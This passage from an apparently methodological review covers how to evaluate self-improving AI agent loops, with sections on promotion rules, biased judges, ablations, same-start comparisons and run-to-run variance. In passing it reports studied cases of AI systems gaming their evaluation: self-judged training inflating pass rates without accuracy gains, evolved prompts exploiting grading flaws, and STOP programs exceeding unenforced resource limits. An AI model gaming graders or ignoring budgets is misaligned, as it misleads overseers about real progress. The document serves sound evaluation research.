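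Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a cheaper problem. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies types of forest cover, for 200 rounds. They ran each promotion rule 30 times and counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 held-out examples. With 2,000 evaluation examples, the results were:

| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain | Overstatement of the gain |
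|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scorer, if it beats the current version | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Significance test at 5% for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points | 0.31 points |
| Same test, with the 5% split evenly over the run | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

REUSE did much better than the even split, probably because it allows more error early on, when large improvements are easiest to find. In the example above, its first-round threshold is 25 times as lenient as the even split's.

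In this experiment, REUSE produced a more trustworthy record of promotions than the simplest rule, but the final classifiers were equally good. Almost one in five of the simplest rule's promotions was false. Its overstatement was small for a loop that scored up to 1,600 candidates. The null calculation would allow an overstatement of nearly 4 points on 2,000 examples. With 10,000 evaluation examples, both rules gained 7.19 points, and the simplest rule still made 71 false promotions.

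The guarantee is expensive to obtain for agents. At 50 cents per task, as in the earlier example, evaluating one candidate on 2,000 tasks costs $1,000. The improver also can't learn from failures on the evaluation tasks, so the developers need separate tasks for feedback. A public benchmark may not meet the first condition, since the improver's language model may have seen it in training.

Gao and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee. Their rule, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent worse by a set tolerance or more. It requires evidence only that a candidate isn't much worse than the current version, which takes less data than showing that it is better. The rule compares the two versions one task at a time, updates a running measure of evidence, and accepts the candidate as soon as the evidence reaches the round's threshold. A correction makes the test stricter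 on tasks that earlier rounds have already used. A language model allocates part of the error budget to each candidate, and the guarantee holds even if it does so badly.

The experiments tested TRUST for 30 rounds on three benchmarks with two language models, using up to 40 tasks per round from a pool of 200. On average, 45.6% of the changes accepted by a simple rule that keeps any change with a higher score did not improve results on the test tasks, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. The average final gain was 24.8 points for TRUST and 23.6 for the simple rule, which did better in two of the six settings. Of two stricter rules, one accepted no changes in any run and the other accepted three in total.

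These results are much better than what TRUST guarantees. With the main experiment's settings, it guarantees only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes lose ten points or more. The guarantee also depends on how strongly TRUST corrects for reused tasks, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right strength from data. The starting agent had deliberate weaknesses, so some early improvements were large and easy to detect. A loop that starts from a well-tuned agent would be a harder test.

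Authors who use such a rule should report its error level, its tolerance, the number of evaluation tasks and exactly what information the improver could access. They still need an audit, because a promotion rule can't detect errors that its grader makes consistently.

### When the audit shares the judge's errors

Fresh tasks don't help if the audit grader makes the same mistakes as the development judge. Write $b(s)$ for the amount by which the development judge systematically overrates system $s$, and $\lambda$ for how strongly the audit grader shares this bias. Chen and colleagues show that

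$$\text{expected audited gain} - \text{expected true gain} = \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[b(S_T) - b(S_0)\big]$$

provided the audit's other errors average zero for every system the loop might select. If the grader's errors have nothing to do with the judge's, $\lambda$ is 0. If the same judge does both jobs in the same way, $\lambda$ is 1. A constant bias does no harm, because it cancels when we subtract the first score from the last. The danger is that the loop finds changes that increase the bias.

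In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small language model answered grade-school math problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy on a hidden check against the correct answers went from 0.21 to 0.20. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen.

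Other judges accepted many of the same wrong answers. The first two columns of figures below are from Zhou, for one of three training runs. The last two follow from Zhou's error rates and show what an audit by each judge would have reported, although accuracy had not improved:

| Audit grader | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Apparent gain | Implied $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
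| The model itself (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% | 20 points | 1 |
| Larger model of the same family (Qwen3-14B) | 57% | 77% | 15 points | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 12 points | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 5 points | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% | 7 points | 0.4 |

Using a grader from another company reduces the shared bias but doesn't remove it, and neither does requiring several graders to agree.

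Zhou deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, because a judge can overrate a system only on wrong answers. When the model could reason and got most answers right, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was about 0.1. A loop working on problems near the limit of its ability gets more answers wrong, so the judge has more chances to overrate it.

Selection alone can produce the same effect. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and had a judge select the one it rated highest. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true pass rate. With 16 to choose from, the gap was 59 points, while the share of selected programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

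The most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was grading. When told only to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it commit to an answer first cut this to 1%. The remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem and a program can match the answer exactly. On the coding problems, it made the smallest judge slightly worse.

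For each score, a report should name the grader, include its instructions, and give its error rate against an independent reference, such as executable tests, a panel of experts or a fixed set of labelled answers. Researchers should measure the error rate on the finished agent's outputs. Zhou's judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards, so a check done only before training would have understated its final error rate.

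### Evaluators that evolve with the agent

The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves its evaluators during the search, which is useful for tasks that have no automatic test, such as writing proofs. It divides the search into periods and keeps one evaluator fixed in each. Meanwhile, it tests new evaluators on a fixed set of examples with human grades or other known answers. At the end of a period, the best new evaluator replaces the current one if it scores higher. The search then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and rescores old agents only when it needs them.

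This keeps scores within a period comparable, but it provides no common scale for proofs from different periods. Iacob and colleagues therefore choose the best prover in each period and then have a separate panel of three graders score its proofs from 0 to 7. One of the three is the grader that evolved in the same search:

| Prover | All three graders | Without the evolved grader |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, best prover | 4.33 | 4.03 |
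| IMO25, a prover designed by people | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, with a fixed evaluator | 3.73 | 3.60 |

The evolved prover leads only when its own grader is on the panel. If the three graders count equally, the evolved grader gave its own prover about 4.9 and the human-designed one about 4.1. The evolved grader may be right, since it agreed with human grades more often than the other graders in the study. It may also share blind spots with the prover, which learned to satisfy evaluators from the same search. With standard errors of about 0.4, the evidence supports a tie between the two provers. The evolved prover earned full marks on 48% of gradings, compared with 55% for the human-designed one. Iacob and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the second column, which every study with an evolving evaluator should include.

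The same check gives a different result for their system that writes scientific papers. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of its papers, compared with 21.8% for the writer from the fixed-evaluator search. Without the evolved reviewer, the averages are 43.7% and 25.7%, so most of the lead remains. But the reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 5% of the evolved writer's papers and another 86%. The reviewer that accepted 86% also accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. No human reviewer read any of the papers, so all four AI reviewers could share a preference for the way AI systems write.

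## Ablations and comparisons that show which part produced the gain

An audit compares whole systems, so it can't show which part produced a gain. If the example coding agent solves 40% of fresh tasks before the loop and 60% afterwards, the gain could have come from its memory, a new testing tool, the improver's rewritten prompt or some combination of these. To find out, researchers run *ablations*, in which they remove, freeze or replace one component and measure what changes.

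### Removing, freezing and replacing

Suppose the agent keeps a memory of lessons from earlier failures, and the loop adds to it every round. Researchers can ablate this memory in three ways, and each estimates something different:

| What researchers do to the memory | What the change in score estimates |
|---|---|
| Remove it, along with every instruction that mentions it | The effect of having a memory at all, including the cost of a longer prompt |
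| Freeze it as it stood at the start or after a chosen round | The effect of continuing to update it |
| Replace its contents with unrelated text of the same length | The effect of what the lessons contain |

An agent might solve 50 tasks with its memory, 44 with the memory removed, and 41 with the memory replaced by unrelated text of the same length. Removing the memory loses 6 tasks, which is the difference that matters when deciding whether to keep it. But the unrelated text leaves the agent 3 tasks worse off than having no memory, so the lessons themselves may add about 9 tasks. That larger difference is the one to use when asking whether the agent learns useful lessons. A null control makes the same kind of replacement in the loop's feedback or proposals.

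Researchers can't always remove a component without replacing it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent that edits its own code. The loop stores every working version in an archive and can branch from any of them. To test the archive, the team compared this loop with one that always continued from the latest version still able to edit code. A different substitute, such as always continuing from the highest-scoring version, might have done better or worse, so a report should name the substitute and not just write "no archive".

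### Ablating the finished agent or rerunning the loop

Researchers can remove a component from the finished agent and test what remains, which shows whether the agent relies on that component. To find out whether the self-improvement loop needed the component to reach the same performance, they have to rerun the whole loop without it, which takes more compute.

Deleting the archive after the last round wouldn't change the finished agent's score, because the agent doesn't use it to solve tasks. But the loop that ran without an archive did worse, because one bad edit made every later improvement harder.

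A component can also contribute to a gain and then become redundant. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three operators, which generate training data, edit the harness and train the model. In a typical sequence, the system adds harness entries that make the model check its work, trains the model on attempts made with those entries, and then deletes the entries if accuracy holds without them. An ablation of the finished system would not show the effect of the deleted entries, even though they helped produce the training data.

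The two tests can disagree in the other direction too. If ten of the agent's prompts call a custom testing tool, deleting the tool at the end will break all ten. But a loop that never had the tool would have written different prompts and might have produced an equally good agent.

Ablated runs need an audit as much as the main run does. Chen and colleagues describe RRSI, a method for evolving harnesses with regularizers, constraints meant to discourage overfitting. Without the regularizers, the loop reached the highest development score of any condition, 92.8, but it scored 40.3 on tasks unlike those it had evolved on, within a point of an unevolved harness. Development scores alone would have made the regularizers look harmful.

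Reruns take a long time. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, takes about two weeks. Five runs each of the full system and two ablations would take 30 weeks, run one after another. A team that can only ablate the finished agent can still publish the results, as long as it claims only that the agent relies on the component.

### When components interact

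A common design removes one component at a time from the full system. This can mislead when components affect one another. Suppose researchers test a memory and a testing tool in all four combinations, and the agent solves these percentages of fresh tasks:

| | Without the testing tool | With the testing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Without the memory | 40 | 45 |
| With the memory | 45 | 60 |

Removing either component from the full system costs 15 points. The two losses add up to 30, although the total gain is only 20. Adding either component to the baseline gains 5 points, which makes the pair look worth 10. The discrepancy comes from the *interaction*, the extra gain from having both:

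$$60 - 45 - 45 + 40 = 10$$

For example, the memory might record which tests are worth running, which helps little unless the agent can run them. Removing one component at a time counts the 10 points that require both components twice, and adding one at a time leaves them out. Splitting them equally would credit each component with a total of 10 points, but that is only a convention, and the four scores are more informative.

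Interactions can also be negative. If either component alone brought the agent to 55 and both together brought it to 60, removing either one would lower the score by only 5 points. A developer who saw only those two results might drop both components to save money, and lose 20 points.

An interaction is harder to measure than the effect of a single removal because it combines four averages instead of two. If each average has standard error $s$ and the runs are independent, the standard error is $\sqrt{2}\,s$ for the effect of a removal and $2s$ for the interaction. Researchers therefore need twice as many runs per condition to estimate the interaction with the same precision.

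The number of combinations also doubles with every component, so five components need 32 conditions. A smaller design needs only 12: the baseline, the full system, each component alone, and the full system without each component. If adding a component to the baseline raises the score much less than removing it from the full system lowers it, the component probably depends on something else in the system, and researchers can test the pairs most likely to interact.

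Tan and colleagues' main comparison shows how much the combination can matter. They applied every condition to the same language model with the same total budget, and each figure averages results from five seeds on four benchmarks:

| Condition | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Generating training data only | 2.8 |
| Editing the harness only | 6.6 |
| Training the model only | 3.9 |
| All three, in random order | 4.5 |
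| All three, in a fixed order chosen by people | 7.3 |
| All three, with a fixed rule for choosing the next one | 7.3 |
| Full system | 10.9 |

Using all three operators in random order did worse than editing the harness alone. The budget was the same, so money spent on the other two operators was not available for the harness. Readers can't put these figures into the interaction formula, because each single-operator condition spent its whole budget on one operator, while the full system divided the budget.

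Tan and colleagues attribute the full system's 3.6-point lead over the fixed schedules to the choice of order. That is plausible, but the full system can also rewrite how each operator proposes changes, and no condition in the comparison switches off only this ability. The comparison also has no condition with just two operators, so it doesn't show whether the system needs all three.

### What to report for each ablation

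Chance differences between runs affect ablations too. El and colleagues trace these differences partly to errors that spread through an agent's chains of reasoning and to chance scores that redirect the search. A single ablated run that ends below the main run may therefore have done so by chance. Each ablation needs its own repeated runs, and its own interval because those runs may vary more or less than the main condition's.

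Each ablation also needs its own entry for resources. Removing a memory shortens the prompts, for instance, and the loop can either save the money or spend it on more candidates. With invented figures for the coding agent, audited on 60 fresh tasks, a report might look like this:

| Ablation | Complete runs | Spending per run | Change in tasks solved (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory emptied in the finished agents | No new runs; agents from five main runs | $30 | −2 (−4 to 0) |
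| Loop rerun without a memory | 5 | $5,000, for 112 candidates instead of 100 | −6 (−11 to −1) |
| Loop rerun with a fixed improver | 3 | $4,700, for 94 candidates | −3 (−10 to +4) |
| No memory and a fixed improver | Not run, to save $25,000 | – | Unknown |

The first two rows suggest that the memory mattered more during the search than it does to the finished agent. The third row is inconclusive. Its interval, −10 to +4, includes both a large loss and a small gain, so it doesn't show that the improver made no difference. Authors should include the last row because readers may otherwise assume that the two components act independently.

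### Letting the improver change

The improver is a component too, and an evolving-versus-frozen comparison ablates it by freezing it in one of two runs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, starts with a simple agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the loop picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads its own test logs, proposes a feature and writes it into a copy of its code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Because the same agent solves the tasks and makes the improvements, any change to its code may affect how well it does either.

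For the frozen condition, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write every edit, while the agents it edited continued to change. Its edits helped in the early rounds, but the gains soon tapered off. The full system rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, and from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. The comparison supports the claim that letting the improver change led to better agents under this search procedure.

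The size of the advantage is less certain, because the comparison uses scores on the same tasks that guided the search. The best agent gained 16.5 points on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 24 on the subset. A fair estimate of the advantage would require testing the best agent from the frozen run on the full benchmark too.

A comparison of this kind can't show that later agents write better edits than the original agent. The frozen run may have slowed down because the original agent was poor at improving agents, or because its early edits produced agents that were harder to improve. Since the archive keeps every working agent, researchers could test this directly by giving one copy of an agent from round 40 to the original agent and another to a later agent, then auditing the two edited copies.

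### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself, because self-modification is a coding task. If that were reliably true, researchers could judge an agent's ability to improve itself by its coding score, without a separate experiment.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) used completed searches to test how well an agent's own score predicts the best score among its descendants. In searches by the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, another self-improving coding agent, it was 0.44 and 0.27, respectively. An agent's own score thus accounts for only about 7% to 19% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

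Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead chooses which agent to develop by pooling the test results of the agent and all its descendants. This estimate had a correlation with its target of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The team excluded the branch containing the best descendant so that the estimate couldn't include its own target.

These correlations are rough. Scores from a few dozen tasks are noisy, which weakens the correlations, and an agent with many descendants is more likely to have one that scores well by luck. Each figure also comes from a different search tree. Still, the correlations are low enough that a high score on coding tasks is poor evidence that an agent is a good improver.

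An agent can have successful descendants without being a good improver. Its code may be so clean and well organized that almost any improver could build on it. Wang and colleagues measure how promising an agent is as a starting point and as an improver together. This combined measure is the right one for deciding where to spend a search budget, but it can't establish that one agent writes better edits than another.

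The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine were also compared from the same initial agent, with 800 task evaluations each. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks after a search that took 517 CPU-hours, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32 after 1,231 CPU-hours. This compares two search methods, so it doesn't test whether a later improver is better than an earlier one. The methods also differ in when they evaluate agents, how they use parallel processors and how they choose the final agent, so we can't attribute all of the saved CPU time to the clade estimate.

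### Why more runs do not solve the problem

Chen and colleagues explain the difficulty with two agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. During a run, the earlier improver works on A and the later one on B:

| | Gain from agent A | Gain from agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (in the data) | 0.8 (missing) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (missing) | 0.8 (in the data) |

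The gain per round rises from 0.1 to 0.8, and it looks as if the improver got much better. But each column contains the same number twice, so the improvers are equally good. To see where the 0.7 comes from, write $g(s, I)$ for the average audited gain when improver $I$ works on agent $s$ with a fixed budget. The rise then splits into two parts:

$$g(B, I_2) - g(A, I_1) = \underbrace{g(B, I_2) - g(B, I_1)}_{\text{better improver: } 0} + \underbrace{g(B, I_1) - g(A, I_1)}_{\text{easier start: } 0.7}$$

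Both parts contain $g(B, I_1)$, which the run never measured. If the earlier improver would have gained only 0.1 from B, the whole 0.7 would be due to a better improver, and the run would have produced the same data. Matching the agents' scores doesn't help, since A and B already have the same score.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version. If the agent's state, including any relevant history, fully determines which improver the loop uses next, then any set of results could also have occurred if the choice of improver had no effect. Repeating the run a thousand times would measure the two known cells more precisely but provide no data for the other two.

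Real loops may be less rigid than this. Random updates can leave two runs with the same agent but different improvers, and comparing those runs is informative. But a loop that edits its improver only through its own accepted changes will produce few such pairs, so researchers usually have to create the missing combinations themselves.

### The same-start comparison

A same-start comparison fills an empty cell by giving both improvers the same agent. For the coding agent, it would go as follows:

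1. **Choose the starting agents in advance.** With one starting agent, the result applies to that agent. With several from a declared list, researchers can report an average.
2. **Copy everything.** Both copies need the same weights, prompts, memory and tools. The later improver mustn't bring along notes with partial solutions, as happened with SwarmRSI.
3. **Use the improvers that the loop kept.** *What Improves, Who Drives It* counts a revision as recursive improvement only if the loop retains it and uses it to produce later versions.
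4. **Give both the same budget and enforce it from outside.** An improver that can edit its own limits may win by ignoring them.
5. **Repeat each improver's work.** Either one may get a lucky sequence of edits.
6. **Audit the resulting agents.** Both sets need the same fresh tasks, the same grader and the same running budget.
7. **Report each improver's gain as well as the difference, with an interval.** A tie is also a result, and the developers of a system called AIDE² published theirs as inconclusive.

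#### STOP, an early example

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues used this design in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), before most of the systems in this field existed. They started with a short program that asks a language model for improved versions of a piece of code and returns the best one. They ran this program on its own source code, then ran the improved program on itself, and so on. Because the language model never changed, they don't call this full recursive self-improvement.

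To allow comparison, each successive improver started from the same basic solution to a puzzle. The program has to work out, from partly mislabelled examples, which bits of a string determine its label. The improved solutions were then tested on 50 new instances. With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose after one to three rounds of self-improvement, but it fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models. Only 3 of 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%.

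GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed edits that did little harm to a short puzzle solution but broke the longer improver program. The same loop can therefore improve the improver with one model and make it worse with another, so a report should name the model as part of the result. All three models are now several generations old, so the numbers mean little for current systems.

Zelikman and colleagues then compared one of the better improvers with the original on five new kinds of problem, again from identical starting solutions. The selected improver did better on all five, but the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. This shows that a better improver can transfer to new problems, but because they had picked a strong one, it doesn't show how often the loop produces such an improver.

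They also found a reason to enforce budgets from outside. When they didn't strictly enforce the limits on model calls, most programs stayed within the limits at first, but those that went over scored higher, so the loop selected them. Without enforcement, these programs would have looked like better improvers when they were only using more resources.

Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver that is better at puzzles isn't necessarily better at improving itself. A same-start comparison, in which each improver is given the same starting system, shows only how well the improvers work on that kind of system. Authors who claim their system got better at improving agents should therefore use agents as the starting systems, as Tan and colleagues did.

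#### MetaRSI

Tan and colleagues tested a complete system in a same-start comparison published in September 2026. Their loop works in terms, each with its own budget. They gave the original and updated improvers equal budgets and separate copies of the system released after the first term. The original improver gained 4.9 points and the updated one gained 7.2, or 2.3 more.

The updated improver did better on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The largest lead, on the AIME mathematics competition, equals two of 60 problems. This difference is modest, but it is an average over five seeds, and the differences on the other three benchmarks are in the same direction. The equal budgets exclude the resources used to update the improver, which Tan and colleagues recorded separately.

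They then continued both branches through a fifth term. The total gains were 26.2 points with updates to the improver and 20.7 without, so the gap grew from 2.3 points to 5.5. Only the first 2.3 points of that gap were measured from a common starting point. From the third term onwards, the branches contain different systems, and the experiment becomes a comparison between an evolving improver and a frozen one.

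Tan and colleagues describe this widening gap as compounding. However, the gap grew by 2.3 points in the second term and by only 0.7 in the fifth, when the updated branch gained 1.4 points and the other gained 0.7. The updated branch had less left to gain by then, so its improver may still have been getting better, but only a new same-start comparison in each term could show that.

### When the improver and the agent are the same program

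Critics can object that many systems have no separate improver to swap. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same code solves tasks and writes edits, although people wrote the step that turns test logs into instructions for the next edit, and the loop can't change that step. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes this step editable too and combines everything in one program. Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that researchers can pair any improver with any agent, so it may seem to exclude the systems with the strongest claim to be recursive.

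Even when the code can't be separated, researchers can usually assign the roles of editor and target to different copies of the program. They can use a complete copy of the later program as the editor and a copy of an earlier program as the target, then audit only the target. The frozen condition of the Darwin Gödel Machine worked this way, with the original agent editing the code of other agents. For the Polyglot experiments, Zhang and colleagues also used different language models for the two roles, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing edits and o3-mini solving tasks.

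This arrangement can mislead if a later agent copies large parts of its own code into the earlier one, because the target then improves by inheriting finished work. Researchers can reduce this risk by hiding the editor's source code from it during the test, including targets where that code is useless, and checking the edits for copied passages. Only the editor should change between conditions. Chen and colleagues didn't count a transfer experiment with Hyperagents as a same-start comparison because it moved the task-solving part along with the improver.

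The test also measures how well a program improves another program, and a system might be better or worse at editing itself. For some systems, no meaningful swap exists, perhaps because the improver's instructions make sense only inside the agent that wrote them. Researchers can still run the earlier and later systems repeatedly with equal budgets to test whether the later one, as a whole, gains more. A positive result would not show whether the later system is a better improver or is easier to improve.

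## Repeated runs and uncertainty estimates

Ablations and same-start comparisons need repeated runs because a single difference between two scores may be due to chance. Many self-improvement studies report error bars, but these reflect only the variation in what the researchers repeated. In the census, researchers had often repeated the evaluation but not the self-improvement loop.

### Three sources of variation

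An audit score could have come out differently for three reasons:

| Source | What could have been different | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Another 60 tasks might have suited the agent better | Compare results across tasks |
| Randomness in one evaluation | The same agent might solve 37 tasks today and 40 tomorrow | Evaluate the finished agent again |
| Randomness in the loop | A new run might promote different edits and produce a different agent | Run the whole loop again from the same start |

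Current guidance on language-model evaluation concentrates on the first two sources, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls data noise and prediction noise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions they are drawn from. Authors should state which one they are estimating, because only an estimate for the wider population has to account for the choice of tasks. This guidance treats the tested system as fixed, so a study of a self-improvement loop must also account for variation between runs.

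Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured that variation separately. Write $\tau$ for the standard deviation of true performance between finished systems from different runs, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation between repeated evaluations of one system. If researchers complete $R$ runs and evaluate each finished system $k$ times on fixed tasks, the variance of the average score is

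$$\frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Rk}$$

Further evaluations increase $k$, which reduces only the second term. With $\tau = 4$ points and $\sigma = 3$ points, ten evaluations give very different precision depending on how many runs they cover:

| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| One run, evaluated ten times | 4.1 points |
| Two runs, evaluated five times each | 3.0 points |
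| Five runs, evaluated twice each | 2.0 points |
| Ten runs, evaluated once each | 1.6 points |

A team with only one run would underestimate its standard error, which is 4.1. Its ten scores have a standard deviation of about 3, so it would calculate $3/\sqrt{10} = 0.9$ and report an error bar less than a quarter of the correct size. The team can't estimate $\tau$ from these scores because they all come from the same agent.

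*RecurSciBench* reports error bars that cover only variation between repeated tests of the same version. The starting version of EvoScientist averaged 0.505 and one evolved version averaged 0.509, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.004. These tests therefore don't show a clear difference between the two versions. The standard errors also don't indicate how well another evolved version would do.

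Even a very large number of evaluations can't show how much a method's results vary between runs if they all test the output of one run. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, collected about 720,000 task attempts and repeated most conditions three times with the same frozen skills, which are written instructions for the agent. One skill, which an automatic method had optimized on a small model, cut a stronger model's accuracy on a question-answering benchmark from 62.0% to 13.6%. The repeats establish that this skill does harm, but researchers would have to run the method again to find out whether it usually produces such skills.

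### How much runs differ

Zeng and colleagues tested seven methods that evolve prompts, skills, memories or harnesses. They ran each method at least eight times for each model and benchmark, for a total of 1,030 runs. The standard deviation between evaluations of one system ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points, and the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. These values vary too much for authors to safely use a standard deviation measured on someone else's self-improvement loop.

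They also collected 171 results from nine papers on agent evolution. The proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Only six of the 171 results were averaged over more than one run, and none included an estimate of variance.

To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two methods with 80% probability, using a 5% significance test, researchers need about

$$N = 2\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\Delta}\right)^2(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$$

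runs of each method, with one evaluation per run. For a lead of 3.4 points, this comes to between 5 and 23 runs on the four benchmarks in the study. With the standard deviations of 4 and 3 above, it is 34. Evaluating each system ten times brings that down to 23, and no number of evaluations could bring it below 22. The formula relies on the normal distribution, so it gives too few runs when the answer is only three or four.

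A larger effect takes fewer runs to detect, but it may not be a real improvement. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains on twelve benchmarks and found that adding one sentence to the starting prompt typically reproduced 90% of the gain. The sentence usually exploited the grading, for instance by telling the agent to use the only answer format that earned credit. After the team fixed the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Repeated runs wouldn't have exposed this flaw, because the same shortcut could have appeared in every run.

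### Computing an interval over runs

For an interval over runs, each complete run contributes one number, its average audited gain. Suppose the example coding agent's developers complete five runs, evaluate each finished agent twice and find gains of 6, 14, 9, 3 and 13 points. The average $\bar{g}$ is 9.0 and the standard deviation $s$ is 4.6. A 95% interval for the loop's average gain is

$$\bar{g} \pm t_{R-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}}$$

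where $t_{R-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for having estimated the standard deviation from few runs. For five runs it is 2.78, which gives an interval from 3.2 to 14.8 points.

The spread of the five gains already includes evaluation noise, so the developers don't add $\sigma$ separately. They can subtract the noise's variance to estimate the variation between runs. The variance of the gains is 21.5, of which evaluation noise accounts for $3^2/2 = 4.5$. That leaves 17, or a standard deviation of about 4.1 points.

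The interval shrinks quickly over the first few runs:

| Complete runs | Half-width in standard deviations | Half-width if the standard deviation is 4.5 points | Lower bound on the chance of a gain, if every run gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 40 points | 0.22 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 11 points | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 5.6 points | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 3.2 points | 0.74 |

Two runs give a nearly useless interval because the spread is estimated from a single difference between two scores, which may be small by chance. Adding a third run narrows the interval more than adding any later run. Developers who expect a standard deviation of 4.5 points and care about gains of 6 points or more should plan for at least five runs.

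Three runs can be enough when the gain is large. *MedicalRSI* (2026) describes a loop that trains a medical agent and improves its harness. Three complete runs scored 85.1%, 81.1% and 86.2%, which gives an interval of about 77% to 91%. The strongest baseline scored 62.8%. It is also a trained model, so its score would vary between runs, but it would have to vary a great deal to close that gap.

Smaller gains need more runs. *Evolve as a Team* (2026) explains that its three attempts per task capture only evaluation variance, and so repeats the full evolution of its multi-agent system, Meta-Team, three times. The paper calls the gains stable because the standard deviations are small. With three runs of each method, however, the intervals for Meta-Team's lead over MASFly, the next best method, are wide:

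| Benchmark | Meta-Team | MASFly | Lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Pro-Ansible | 53.1 | 44.8 | 8.3 (4.3 to 12.3) |
| ResearchRubrics | 53.7 | 50.1 | 3.6 (−0.7 to 7.9) |
| GAIA2-mini | 46.9 | 44.2 | 2.7 (−2.0 to 7.4) |

Only the lead on SWE-Pro-Ansible is clear. The other two may be real, but three runs can't establish them.

Some readers care less about the average gain than about whether their own run is likely to succeed. If each run gains with probability $p$, all $R$ runs gain with probability $p^R$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the one-sided 95% lower bound in the last column of the table:

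$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/R}$$

Three successes in three runs are compatible with a loop that fails more often than it succeeds. Five successes in a row are needed to raise the lower confidence bound on the success rate above one half. If nine of ten runs show a gain, the exact binomial bound is 0.61. Authors need to define a gain before they count gains, because an unchanged agent has about an even chance of scoring higher on a second evaluation. A minimum margin, such as five points, excludes most of these false successes.

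A t interval can mislead when runs fall into two groups, such as runs that promoted nothing and runs that improved a lot, because the average describes neither group. Authors should publish the result of every run, which takes one line of a table.

#### The starting score

All five gains in the example subtract the same starting score. If that score happens to be 3 points too low, every gain is 3 points too high, and the interval over runs doesn't include this error. If the developers evaluate the starting agent only twice, the error in its average score adds $3^2/2 = 4.5$ to the variance of the average gain and raises its standard error from 2.0 to 2.9. With twenty evaluations of the starting agent, the standard error is 2.1. At 50 cents per task, twenty evaluations on 60 tasks cost $600, much less than another $5,000 run.

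### Uncertainty from the tasks

Suppose the agent originally solved 30 of 60 audit tasks, and the improved version reliably solves those 30 and nine more, a gain of 15 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of tasks gives a standard error of 8.9 points. Pairing the results by task reduces it to 4.6, because differences in difficulty between tasks affect both versions and cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, since it requires no extra runs.

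The 4.6-point standard error applies to claims about a wider population of tasks. More runs don't reduce it, because every run uses the same 60 tasks. In the earlier example with five runs, including it raises the total standard error from 2.0 to about 5.1 points. Developers who want to generalize to new tasks should therefore spend any additional budget on more tasks.

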